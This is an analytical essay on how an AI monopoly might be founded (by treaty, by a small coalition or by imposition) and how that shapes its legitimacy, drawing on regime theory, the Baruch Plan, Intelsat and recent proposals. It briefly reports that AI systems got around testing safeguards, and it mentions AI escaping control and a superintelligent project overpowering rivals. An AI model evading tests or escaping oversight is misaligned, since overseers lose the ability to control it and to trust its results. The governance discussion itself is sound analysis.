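# How the founding route of an AI monopoly shapes its legitimacy and durability

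## What an AI monopoly is and three ways to found one

An AI monopoly is a single body that is the only one permitted, or the only one able, to develop frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time). The body could be an international agency, a consortium of governments, one government's project or a private company. Discussion of the idea is mostly about future AGI (artificial general intelligence), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work that people do, because whoever controls such systems might also control much else. As of December 2026, no AI monopoly exists. Several companies compete at the frontier, and no treaty reserves frontier development for one body.

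An organization can be the only one allowed to train frontier models without being the only one able to, or the reverse. A treaty could give one agency the exclusive right to train them while some state went on doing so in secret, so that right would depend on inspection and penalties. A project could also be the only one with the chips, money and expertise for the work, although nobody had granted it an exclusive right. Its monopoly would then last only as long as its technical lead.

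The usual argument for a monopoly is safety. A developer with no close competitor has less reason to cut corners and more time to slow down when a system behaves badly, and one organisation's models are easier to protect from theft than those of ten organisations. Opponents fear that concentrating so much power would lead to autocracy, and that a monopoly's errors would go uncorrected because no rival could expose them or do better. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a collection of research notes, reports that proposals for an international AI project generally require all frontier development to take place inside it. One of its notes argues for a narrower rule that would limit only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research.

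### Three founding routes

A founding route is the way a monopoly is created. Under general consent, most states, including the rival AI powers, negotiate and ratify a treaty that creates the monopoly and gives it its exclusive right. The states best placed to compete with the monopoly have then agreed not to. This could begin with the global convention that Forethought sketches, in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI crossed set thresholds and convene other nations to draft treaties.

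A small coalition is quicker to assemble. A few states agree on terms, start work, and invite others to join later on those terms. The Forethought collection includes one such proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", a project led by the United States and named after the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Countries outside the coalition would receive benefits from the project but would have had no say in whether to create it.

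The remaining route is imposition, in which an actor gains a decisive lead, meaning an advantage that no rival or group of rivals could resist, and sets terms that others cannot refuse. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this might happen without anyone planning it. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions and which principles its systems will follow, and the obvious choice is to give its own governing board the last word. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence, the board would command systems far more capable than anyone else's. It might be able to disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or stop other developers by sabotage, persuasion or force. The project could still hand power back, but that would be its own choice. Forethought treats this scenario as speculative, since nobody knows how fast or how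 concentrated such progress would be.

The three routes differ in whose agreement they require. A treaty among all the AI powers requires every one of them to agree, while a coalition requires only its founders to agree. An actor with a decisive lead can impose a monopoly without anyone else's agreement. This makes imposition the fastest route for an actor capable of it, but also the hardest to justify to everyone else.

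### Young's spontaneous, negotiated and imposed orders

*Regime dynamics* (Young, 1982) divides international regimes by origin into spontaneous, negotiated and imposed orders. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which states' expectations converge in one field, such as trade. A regime differs from an organisation, which is a material entity. An AI monopoly would be an organisation, and the understanding that nobody else builds frontier AI would be the regime around it. Young's categories describe how that understanding could arise.

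Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, restated the division. A spontaneous order arises from converging expectations, without any conscious effort by the participants to create it. A negotiated order is an explicit agreement that the parties reach after long bargaining. An imposed order is the arrangement preferred by a single powerful actor, or sometimes a small coalition, that gets others to comply. Krasner distinguishes two methods of imposition. The dominant actor can use open sanctions and incentives or, more subtly, rearrange weaker actors' options so that the behaviour it wants is the best choice left to them. A leader in AI could threaten a rival's data centres, or it could offer cheap access to its own systems on condition that the rival build none.

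According to Krasner, Young held that imposed orders are likely to disintegrate after a major shift in underlying power. Krasner's example is colonialism, whose norms collapsed as the European states that upheld them lost power. In Young's forecast, however, an imposed order that succeeds for long enough creates habits of obedience, and the people it was forced on may come to regard it as legitimate. It should therefore be most at risk in its early years, before those habits have formed.

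Habit also sustains spontaneous orders. People first adopt a practice because it suits them, and later they feel bound by it. Krasner compares this to the twinge of discomfort most American drivers would feel at running a red light at an empty intersection.

Negotiated orders are hard to establish. Young noted that the effort needed to reach a settlement rises rapidly as the group grows, and Levy and colleagues found that two decades or more can pass between an issue's arrival on the international agenda and an agreement, as happened with Antarctica and the northern fur seal. That effort later helps the regime last, because members who worked so hard to build an arrangement are slow to abandon it and start again. For AI, the delay matters more than this durability, because a treaty that took twenty years would very probably arrive after the question was already settled.

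Young listed three sources of pressure on any regime, however it was founded: its internal contradictions, shifts in the underlying structure of power, and outside forces, including technological change. Technological change could threaten an AI monopoly directly, since a cheaper way to train powerful models, discovered anywhere, could suddenly end its exclusive ability to build them. But Young's warning about imposed orders applies only if power shifts, and a monopoly over the most powerful technology of its day might be able to prevent that.

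Some scholars doubted that origins matter at all. Krasner reports Susan Strange's view that the arrangements others called "regimes" were easily upset whenever bargaining power or national interests changed. If Strange was right, a freely negotiated AI treaty would be no sturdier than a dictated one, and the founding route would matter little. The postwar trade regime is evidence against the strong form of that view. Levy and colleagues point out that the United States took the lead in building it, and that it survived the relative decline of American economic dominance from the 1970s on. The case also counts somewhat against a simple reading of Young, depending on how far one thinks the United States imposed the trade rules.

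Young's scheme only partly matches the three routes to an AI monopoly. General consent produces a negotiated order and imposition an imposed one, but a small coalition produces an order that is both, because its founders negotiate with one another and then impose the result on everyone else. None of the routes produces a spontaneous order. The closest case would be a monopoly that formed because every competitor gave up one by one. Even then, the survivor could set its own terms, and outsiders would soon find it hard to distinguish this from imposition.

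### Two senses of legitimacy

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense, or in principle, if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense, or in fact, if people widely believe that it has that right. People who argue over whether the World Trade Organization (WTO) is legitimate usually disagree about the right itself, so an opinion poll would not settle their argument.

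An AI monopoly could have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A carefully designed agency might deserve obedience but meet only suspicion. People might also believe that a monopoly has a right to rule when it doesn't. This second case is more worrying than it is with ordinary institutions, because Forethought lists persuasion among the ways a project with superintelligence might get its way. If a ruling body can make people believe in its right to rule, their belief is no longer good evidence that it has that right.

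Buchanan and Keohane divide the right to rule into two parts. An institution's officials must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance with them. The people subject to the rules must also have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, and these reasons must hold whatever they think of a given rule. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules, for example, has such a reason to follow even the ones they think are silly. An AI monopoly would need much of this deference, because states would have to give up frontier AI even when they thought the monopoly was using it badly. Legitimacy does not require full justice, because people disagree too much about justice to use that standard, and because progress towards justice needs working institutions.

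A claim to legitimacy can rest on fair procedure or good results, which political scientists often call input and output legitimacy. Procedure covers who agreed to the founding, who votes and who can object. Results cover whether the body protects people and does better than the alternatives. The simplest procedural test is whether states consent, but Buchanan and Keohane argue that this is not enough. Many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their own citizens' rights, so their consent cannot make an institution legitimate. Requiring every state to agree would also give tyrannies a veto. Buchanan and Keohane do, however, presume an institution illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. They also require, among other things, that it not persist in serious injustice and that it provide some comparative benefit.

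By that standard, a treaty would not be legitimate just because every AI power signed it, and a coalition of democracies could be legitimate even if some autocracies stayed out. An actor that imposed its monopoly could appeal to little procedure, so it would have to justify itself by results, chiefly the catastrophes it had prevented. It would be hard to show that those catastrophes would otherwise have happened.

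Legitimacy affects a monopoly's durability by affecting why people comply. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that support may be more stable when it rests on moral reasons, since interests change with circumstances and threats are not always credible. Their argument would be harder to apply to a monopoly whose threats were always credible.

### Survival, working order and compliance

An institution is durable if it survives, it keeps doing its job, and its members keep obeying its rules. It can meet one of these conditions while failing another.

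Survival alone is the least informative of these. Levy and colleagues use the term "dead letter regimes" for arrangements with explicit rules that nobody expects anyone to follow, such as the many truces signed in Bosnia. An AI treaty could last for decades this way, keeping a headquarters and meeting annually while its members trained whatever AI systems they liked.

A regime can survive while in poor working order, as the one for protecting the Baltic Sea shows. Its consultative committees cancelled no meetings when relations between East and West deteriorated between 1979 and 1984. Yet studies that Levy and colleagues review judged the regime's initial response to the pollution grossly inadequate, and its members had to strengthen the rules as knowledge improved. Working order is also difficult to measure, because the proper comparison is with what would have happened without the regime.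 For an AI monopoly, that means guessing how an AI race would have turned out if one had taken place.

Compliance is easier to observe. Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of International Regimes*, measure a regime's strength by compliance, particularly when the rules conflict with a state's short-term interests, because following rules that already suit a state is weak evidence of the regime's strength. High compliance does not show that a regime is solving its problem, since the rules may be too weak.

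Most regimes can tolerate a fair amount of cheating. Young observed that perfect compliance with social conventions is uncommon and that they can have influence without it. A trade agreement, for example, survives when one member raises an illegal tariff. An AI monopoly can tolerate much less, because it ends once a single defector trains a model as capable as the monopoly's own, even if everyone else complies. A level of compliance that is healthy in trade or fisheries would therefore be too low to preserve it.

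### How the routes mix

Levy and colleagues describe the three founding processes as "analytic rather than concrete", and say that most actual cases show elements of each. An order can also change character after its founding. Haggard and Simmons cite Thucydides' account of the Delian League, an alliance of Greek cities that Athens first led by consensus and gradually turned into a coercive empire. Orders founded by force can move towards acceptance as people form the habits of obedience that Young described.

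A state's signature is also not proof that it consented freely. Krasner counts the Bretton Woods institutions, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, among the cases in which powerful states shaped the rules and others had little choice but to accept them. The agreement was negotiated, but its specific rules reflected American preferences much more than British ones. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar point about weak democracies and the WTO. Staying out would harm such a state so much that its membership is "hardly voluntary", and consent that is not substantially voluntary does little to legitimate an institution.

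What would have happened to a state that refused to join is therefore a better test of whether an AI monopoly was founded by consent or by imposition than the list of states that ratified the treaty. A state's consent was real if it could have stayed out and gone on much as before, or held out for better terms. The treaty was imposed if refusing meant losing access to chips or to an economy that ran on the monopoly's systems.

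Founders might also combine routes on purpose. Forethought favours a coalition of democracies that would govern the project under an interim arrangement and bind itself to renegotiate after a fixed number of years, as the members of Intelsat did. A small coalition would then act first and could seek wider consent later. By the time of the renegotiation, however, the coalition might hold a decisive lead, which would leave other states with very little leverage.

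## The case for founding it by general consent

The basic argument for general consent is that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the gravest dangers of AI threaten all of humanity, not only the countries that develop it. An AI system that escaped control would endanger people in Kenya as much as people in California, though Kenyans have no vote on what Californian companies may do. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that such a technology "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

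This argument is stronger for a monopoly than for the present market. A country that distrusts one AI developer today can use another or try to build its own systems. Under a monopoly it could do neither, so it has a fair claim to help decide who runs the monopoly and what the monopoly may build.

Supporters also argue that only a treaty that includes the rivals removes the reason to race. Finke describes several developers who want to slow down, or claim to, but expect others to overtake them if they do. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Restraining American companies alone would not solve this, because Chinese models are, by Finke's estimate, only about seven months behind American ones. A coalition without China would have to keep moving fast enough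 to preserve that lead. If China joined, both sides could slow down, provided each could check that the other had done so.

A monopoly founded by general consent may also last longer. A government that helped negotiate the treaty has usually won some concessions and defended the result at home, so it has more to lose if the treaty collapses than a government that had no part in the drafting. Studies of national constitutions give this some support, since those drafted with wider participation tend to last longer. Loyal members would also be more willing to admit inspectors and to report a neighbour's hidden data centre.

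### The Multinational AGI Consortium

The idea of a monopoly founded by treaty largely goes back to *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposed an international laboratory that would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collectively supported by its member states.

To make the consortium exclusive, its members would ban everyone else from training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations, or individual calculations, during training. By most estimates, GPT-4 had already exceeded that. Members would order cloud companies to block larger training runs and would check one another's enforcement. They would also track advanced chips, and deny the chips and the equipment for making them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. As training methods improve,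 developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so the consortium would have to keep lowering the limit.

Its scientists would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that safer designs may perform worse and that unsafe systems would win in a competitive market, so the safety programme depends on the monopoly.

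Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The laboratory would keep its systems off the internet, divide its researchers into separate groups and threaten leakers with prison. It would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore.

Any country could join and receive a share of the benefits. The first benefits would probably be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, which cost little to share. Membership would not guarantee access to the research, however. To limit leaks, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced work. Many members would then give up frontier AI in return for benefits from a laboratory they could not see into. Hausenloy and colleagues say little about how members would vote, which would matter a great deal to those countries.

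It also leaves political feasibility aside. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and a few other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development, beginning with national bans and then turning these into a treaty. Even this plan for general consent would therefore start with something like a small coalition. The plan's chip controls would also penalise countries that refused, so some signatures would not be fully voluntary. A supporter could reply that no country has a right to buy the means of building something that endangers everyone else. That is a reasonable defence of the controls, but it rests on the danger, not on the consent of the countries they target.

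### Limits first and a joint project later

Work from 2025 and 2026 puts the steps in a different order. Finke imagines an agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, and asks when they should raise the cap. Existing treaties offer little guidance. Finke surveyed eight agreements and their successors, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found none that sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

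One condition Finke considers for ending the limits is creating a joint global AI project. It comes from a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, which would require the project to be globally monitored and to proceed "with due caution." Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would remain under the original cap, which would make the project an AI monopoly.

The 2023 plan introduces the ban and the laboratory at the same time. Here the cap comes first, so states could negotiate over votes and benefits under less pressure from a race. Some pressure would remain, because developers could still improve their models through better data and algorithms.

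Finke sees serious drawbacks in this condition. The project's existence would be easy to verify but would not show that anyone had made frontier AI safe. The project could also become powerful compared with any single member state, and governments do not normally set out to create such a body. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in force by staying out.

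Finke's own recommendation is a five-year agreement that does not include a joint project. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, so signatories could respond if an outsider started building one.

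An AI monopoly with that withdrawal clause would be fragile, since any major member could leave and be training its own models within months. But Finke includes the clause largely because some country outside the agreement might be able to build frontier AI. Without that risk, Finke would not recommend one. Supporters of general consent can therefore also argue that as more of the capable states join, each has less need for an easy way out, and all of them can commit more firmly.

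### The calls of September 2026

When the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026, many leaders asked for international control of AI, but their proposals fell well short of a monopoly. Finland and Norway led the main appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which warned that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries backed it at its launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission, and reported that they wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body. Such a body would inspect AI companies without replacing them.

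*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the Security Council. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

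Campaigners went further. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted every country to license AI companies, hold them liable for harm and bar those that failed basic safety requirements from its market. He also wanted countries to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. Andrea Miotti, who had helped write the 2023 consortium proposal, called for an outright ban on superintelligence in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). Robinson and Üzümcü argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and should do the same for AI.

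A ban and a monopoly both require states to stop others from building frontier AI. A ban is easier to agree on because nobody has to decide who runs the one permitted laboratory. Neither would work without the United States, where several of the leading companies are based.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has started its own international AI organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They include Russia and Brazil, but not the United States or any EU country.

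The signed agreement enters into force only after three ratifications, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November. Three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The agreement therefore still needed two more ratifications.

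WAICO's Council has to seek consensus. If every effort fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting can decide. The quorum is two thirds of all members, so with 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision. China could therefore lose a vote in the organisation it founded. If WAICO started work with only three members, any two could meet and make decisions together.

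These rules are generous to small states, but WAICO has little power for them to share. Its mandate covers only civilian AI, and its tasks include training people, matching AI suppliers with users and encouraging open-source development. Spreading AI is nearly the opposite of reserving it for one body, so WAICO is weak evidence that a major AI power would accept equal votes in a monopoly. SESEC also doubts whether formal equality will prevent members from simply adopting Chinese standards.

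### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand its monopoly to an international body. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, passed that January, created a commission on the control of atomic energy, made up of the eleven members of the Security Council and Canada.

The American offer grew out of a report that advisers led by David Lilienthal, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson of the State Department. The advisers concluded that inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to prove what each plant was for while its owner resisted. If only an international authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would only have to find it. The same reasoning supports an AI monopoly, because inspectors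 could treat any large training run outside it as illegal without judging its purpose.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, beginning with the mining of uranium. It would license and inspect less dangerous activities, promote peaceful uses and conduct its own research. Baruch added that punishment for violators must be certain, a point the advisers had not emphasised. Countries would face penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the penalties.

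Under the plan, countries would first agree on a treaty and put its controls into operation, including a survey of the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would release its technical knowledge in stages as the Authority needed it. Once the whole system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later with a proposal that reversed this order. Countries would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months, then work out the controls. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto. The Soviet government objected that the American plan would let foreigners survey its mines and manage its industry while the United States kept its bombs. It expected countries friendly to the United States to dominate the Authority, and without a veto it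 could not stop them from voting to punish it.

American conduct gave the Soviet Union some grounds for suspicion. In July the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, and Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm. In August Truman signed a law restricting the sharing of atomic information even with Britain, a wartime partner in building the bomb.

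On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could only make recommendations. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's reports, and in August 1949 it tested its own atomic bomb.

It is unclear whether a better offer would have succeeded. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he might have rejected any plan that required him to stop. Still, the vote shows that a large majority does little to protect a monopoly when it does not include the one country that could break that monopoly.

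An AI treaty could fail over the same question of who concedes first. The United States might want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it merged its laboratories into a joint project, while China might want those laboratories to stop work before it let inspectors in. China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in atomic weapons in 1946, which should make an even exchange easier to design but also gives each side more reason to think it could win by continuing to compete.

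### Holdouts and delay

Holdouts are a practical problem for general consent. Finke notes that 95 states have signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but that none of them has nuclear weapons. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has about 190 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Although the NPT has survived these exceptions, an AI monopoly would not survive similar ones.

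Supporters can reply that the treaty needs only the countries that could compete. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power to train a leading model. A treaty among the governments that oversee them would cover most of the danger, and Finke expects those governments to press the remaining states to sign. Needing fewer signatories makes the treaty easier to achieve but gives each necessary country great bargaining power. Pressing the remaining states to join also weakens the claim to general consent.

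Delay is a more serious difficulty, although states can move quickly when they want to. WAICO took a year from proposal to signature, and the UN Charter took under nine months from its first full draft to signature. But WAICO demands little of its members, and the Charter was drafted during a world war. A treaty for an AI monopoly would demand more than either and would need inspections that the rivals trusted.

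The best reply to this objection is to cap training first, because a cap requires less of states than a joint laboratory does. But even a cap requires the United States and China to agree, and Trump's speech at the UN suggests that they will not do so soon. Supporters may have to wait for a change of government or an accident serious enough to change minds.

### Whether governments can consent for their people

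Even a treaty that every government signed would face Buchanan and Keohane's objection that undemocratic governments cannot make an institution legitimate by consenting to it. WAICO's members include Belarus, Cuba and Myanmar, none of which holds free national elections. By this standard, signatures from such governments extend a treaty's reach but add little to its legitimacy in principle.

Buchanan and Keohane also expect an institution to give outsiders the reliable information they need to challenge what it does. The laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues describe would be one of the most secretive places in the world. Some of that secrecy is necessary, since stolen models could end the monopoly, but the secrecy would leave even democratic members unable to judge much of what they had consented to. A treaty could partly solve this by giving independent inspectors full access and letting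 them publish their conclusions without the technical details.

Defenders of state consent can accept much of this criticism. Governments control the territory on which data centres stand, and no treaty can stop a government from training AI unless that government complies. Getting a government to sign is therefore useful, whether or not it represents its people. The other routes do not solve the problem of representation either. An American-led coalition, for example, would give no vote to Chinese citizens, who already cannot vote out their own government.

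Another reply is to consult people directly. In September 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a global citizens' assembly in the magazine *Noema*. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the wider population, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly recommended a more liberal abortion law, and voters then removed the constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum. In 2021 a worldwide assembly of 100 people discussed climate change, but its conclusions did not bind any government.

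An assembly of this kind could draft the mandate of an AI monopoly or review its conduct every few years. Because its members would not represent governments, it would avoid part of Buchanan and Keohane's objection. But if the lottery chose members in proportion to population, about one in six would come from China, and some of them might fear punishment for disagreeing with their government. The billions of people not chosen would not have authorised anyone to speak for them. A referendum could supply that authority in some countries, as it did in Ireland, but not in countries without free votes. The AI powers would still have to ratify whatever the assembly proposed.

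## The case for founding it by a small coalition

A small coalition can start work without first settling the rivalry between the United States and China. Its founders may already share intelligence and depend on one another for chips. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares such a coalition with a UN-led project. The coalition would be more feasible, make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and be less likely to stall in the Security Council. The UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which would reduce the risk of a race or a conflict.

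A coalition also spreads control more widely than a project run by one government. Each member has reason to fear that another will dominate it, so each is likely to demand checks before it joins. Forethought adds that few democratic leaders want to become dictators. One country might elect such a leader, but it is much less likely that most members of a coalition would do so at the same time.

The coalition could pay other countries to accept its monopoly. A country that receives part of the profits has less reason to steal the monopoly's models or finance a competitor. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that large gains make such bargains easier, because even a small fraction of the gains would be worth an enormous amount.

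### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" shows how these arguments could be turned into a treaty. It is a tentative research note from January 2026, part of a line of work its author did not plan to continue. The author expects many of the specifics to be wrong but includes them so that others can criticise a concrete plan.

The plan has nine founding states. Five, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but the plan leaves it out to make Chinese membership more likely later. The plan also leaves out China, because the author presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. The author calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population",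 but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country making every decision.

Members would invest in the project and own shares in it. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to later members, including companies. If nearly every country qualified for the reserved shares, Kenya would receive roughly 0.06 percent of the equity. Kenya would earn some income from this but would have no seat on the board of governors, which is limited to countries that provide more than 1 percent of the investment.

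Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies cannot vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AI, what principles it must follow, when to deploy it, which countries are in good standing and whether to amend the treaty. The United States would need almost 15 percentage points of the vote from others to pass a major decision, and the others could not pass one without the United States.

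The note's summary also requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty in its appendix omits this safeguard. Without it, the United States could bypass the other founders by winning over countries that had bought shares later. If companies bought the whole 23 percent instead, and the project counted only the shares that countries held, the American share of the votes would rise to about 68 percent, enough to pass major decisions alone.

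Other safeguards are physical. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of all nine founding states would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy. Each founder would hold part of the weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt the full set, if engineers can make this work. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI, but it is uncertain whether they would make so powerful a member keep its commitments.

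The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 operations outside it, and they would have to let inspectors check that the model could not do much AI research by itself. The monopoly would therefore cover the most dangerous systems and leave some room for other large models.

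A non-member would be in good standing if it kept to the same training limit and did not attack members, for example by hacking them. Besides its equity, it would get access to some of the project's models, the ability to trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It could not buy frontier chips, which the plan reserves for members. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

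All of this would be interim. The members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If the usual rule for amendments applied, the United States could block any new terms.

Forethought wants no single country to control superintelligence, but it also tells American readers that the plan would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI". These aims conflict, and the claim that no single country would be in control is true only of major decisions. American allies might get better terms by bargaining together. For example, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips, and others could close their markets to American AI. Forethought admits that such threats look improbable today but expects them to become more plausible if governments believe that AGI is near.

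### An allied partnership without votes

A related proposal gives American allies fewer formal powers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and leading technology companies. It is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads while allies share the cost and receive different levels of access. Belfield thinks votes could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted, so the American government would notify and consult its partners, then decide itself.

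| | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States on ordinary matters; two thirds of votes on major ones | The United States, after consulting partners |
| How it becomes a monopoly | Members limit training outside the project | Chipmakers sell it the newest chips first, and perhaps eventually nobody else |
| What protects allies | Votes on major decisions, kill switches, divided weights | The option to withdraw |
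| Where the data centres are | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | In the United States |
| China's position | May join later | Stays outside, but may agree to mutual monitoring |

The partnership would begin with a pilot project and expand only if that went well, so governments would not have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at the start. Private developers could continue to train smaller models or adapt the partnership's models, and would join the partnership if they wanted to work at the frontier. Creating a monopoly this way is easier than passing a ban, but it works only while the partnership's members control the supply of chips.

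Belfield ranks the partnership against a corporate project and a purely national one. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, but one argument behind them is persuasive. China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a joint project, because the American president would struggle to bring so many allies and companies into a secret plan.

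Withdrawal is a weaker protection than a vote. It could hurt the United States while the project still needed foreign money and chips, but not much once the project had enough of both. Belfield doubts that a threat by the allies to build a rival project together would be fully credible, since Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence.

### How Intelsat's terms changed

Supporters of a small coalition can point out that the original Intelsat became less American over time. In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network by itself. But it wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race, and a network that served developing countries would win more goodwill if other governments helped run it. The United States also needed those governments to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

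Congress created a company called COMSAT in August 1962 to set up the network. The United States negotiated with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia instead of going through the UN, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote each and the Soviet Union to cause delays. The negotiating countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite the following April and had global coverage by 1969.

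Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system. Forethought says this gave the United States 60.1 percent at first. Later members could hold no more than 17 percent together, and the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On budgets, contracts and some other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

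The Europeans had considered threatening to build their own system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted temporary American control in return for a promise to negotiate permanent terms later. Those talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. The agreements capped the American vote at 40 percent, set up an assembly in which each country had one vote, and began to transfer management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. They also made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems.

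This is good evidence that a narrow founding can widen, and that a dominant founder can accept the loss of its majority. But everyone in the 1964 negotiations expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which is why the Americans tried to make the interim period as long as possible. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have less need to compromise when a similar interim period ended.

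Intelsat also became less of a monopoly as it opened up. The Soviet Union started a small competitor in 1971, and Intelsat later faced domestic satellite systems, then regional ones, then fibre-optic cables, before its members privatised it in 2001. Callers benefited from that competition. If an AI monopoly let its members build their own regional systems, it would no longer be a monopoly.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

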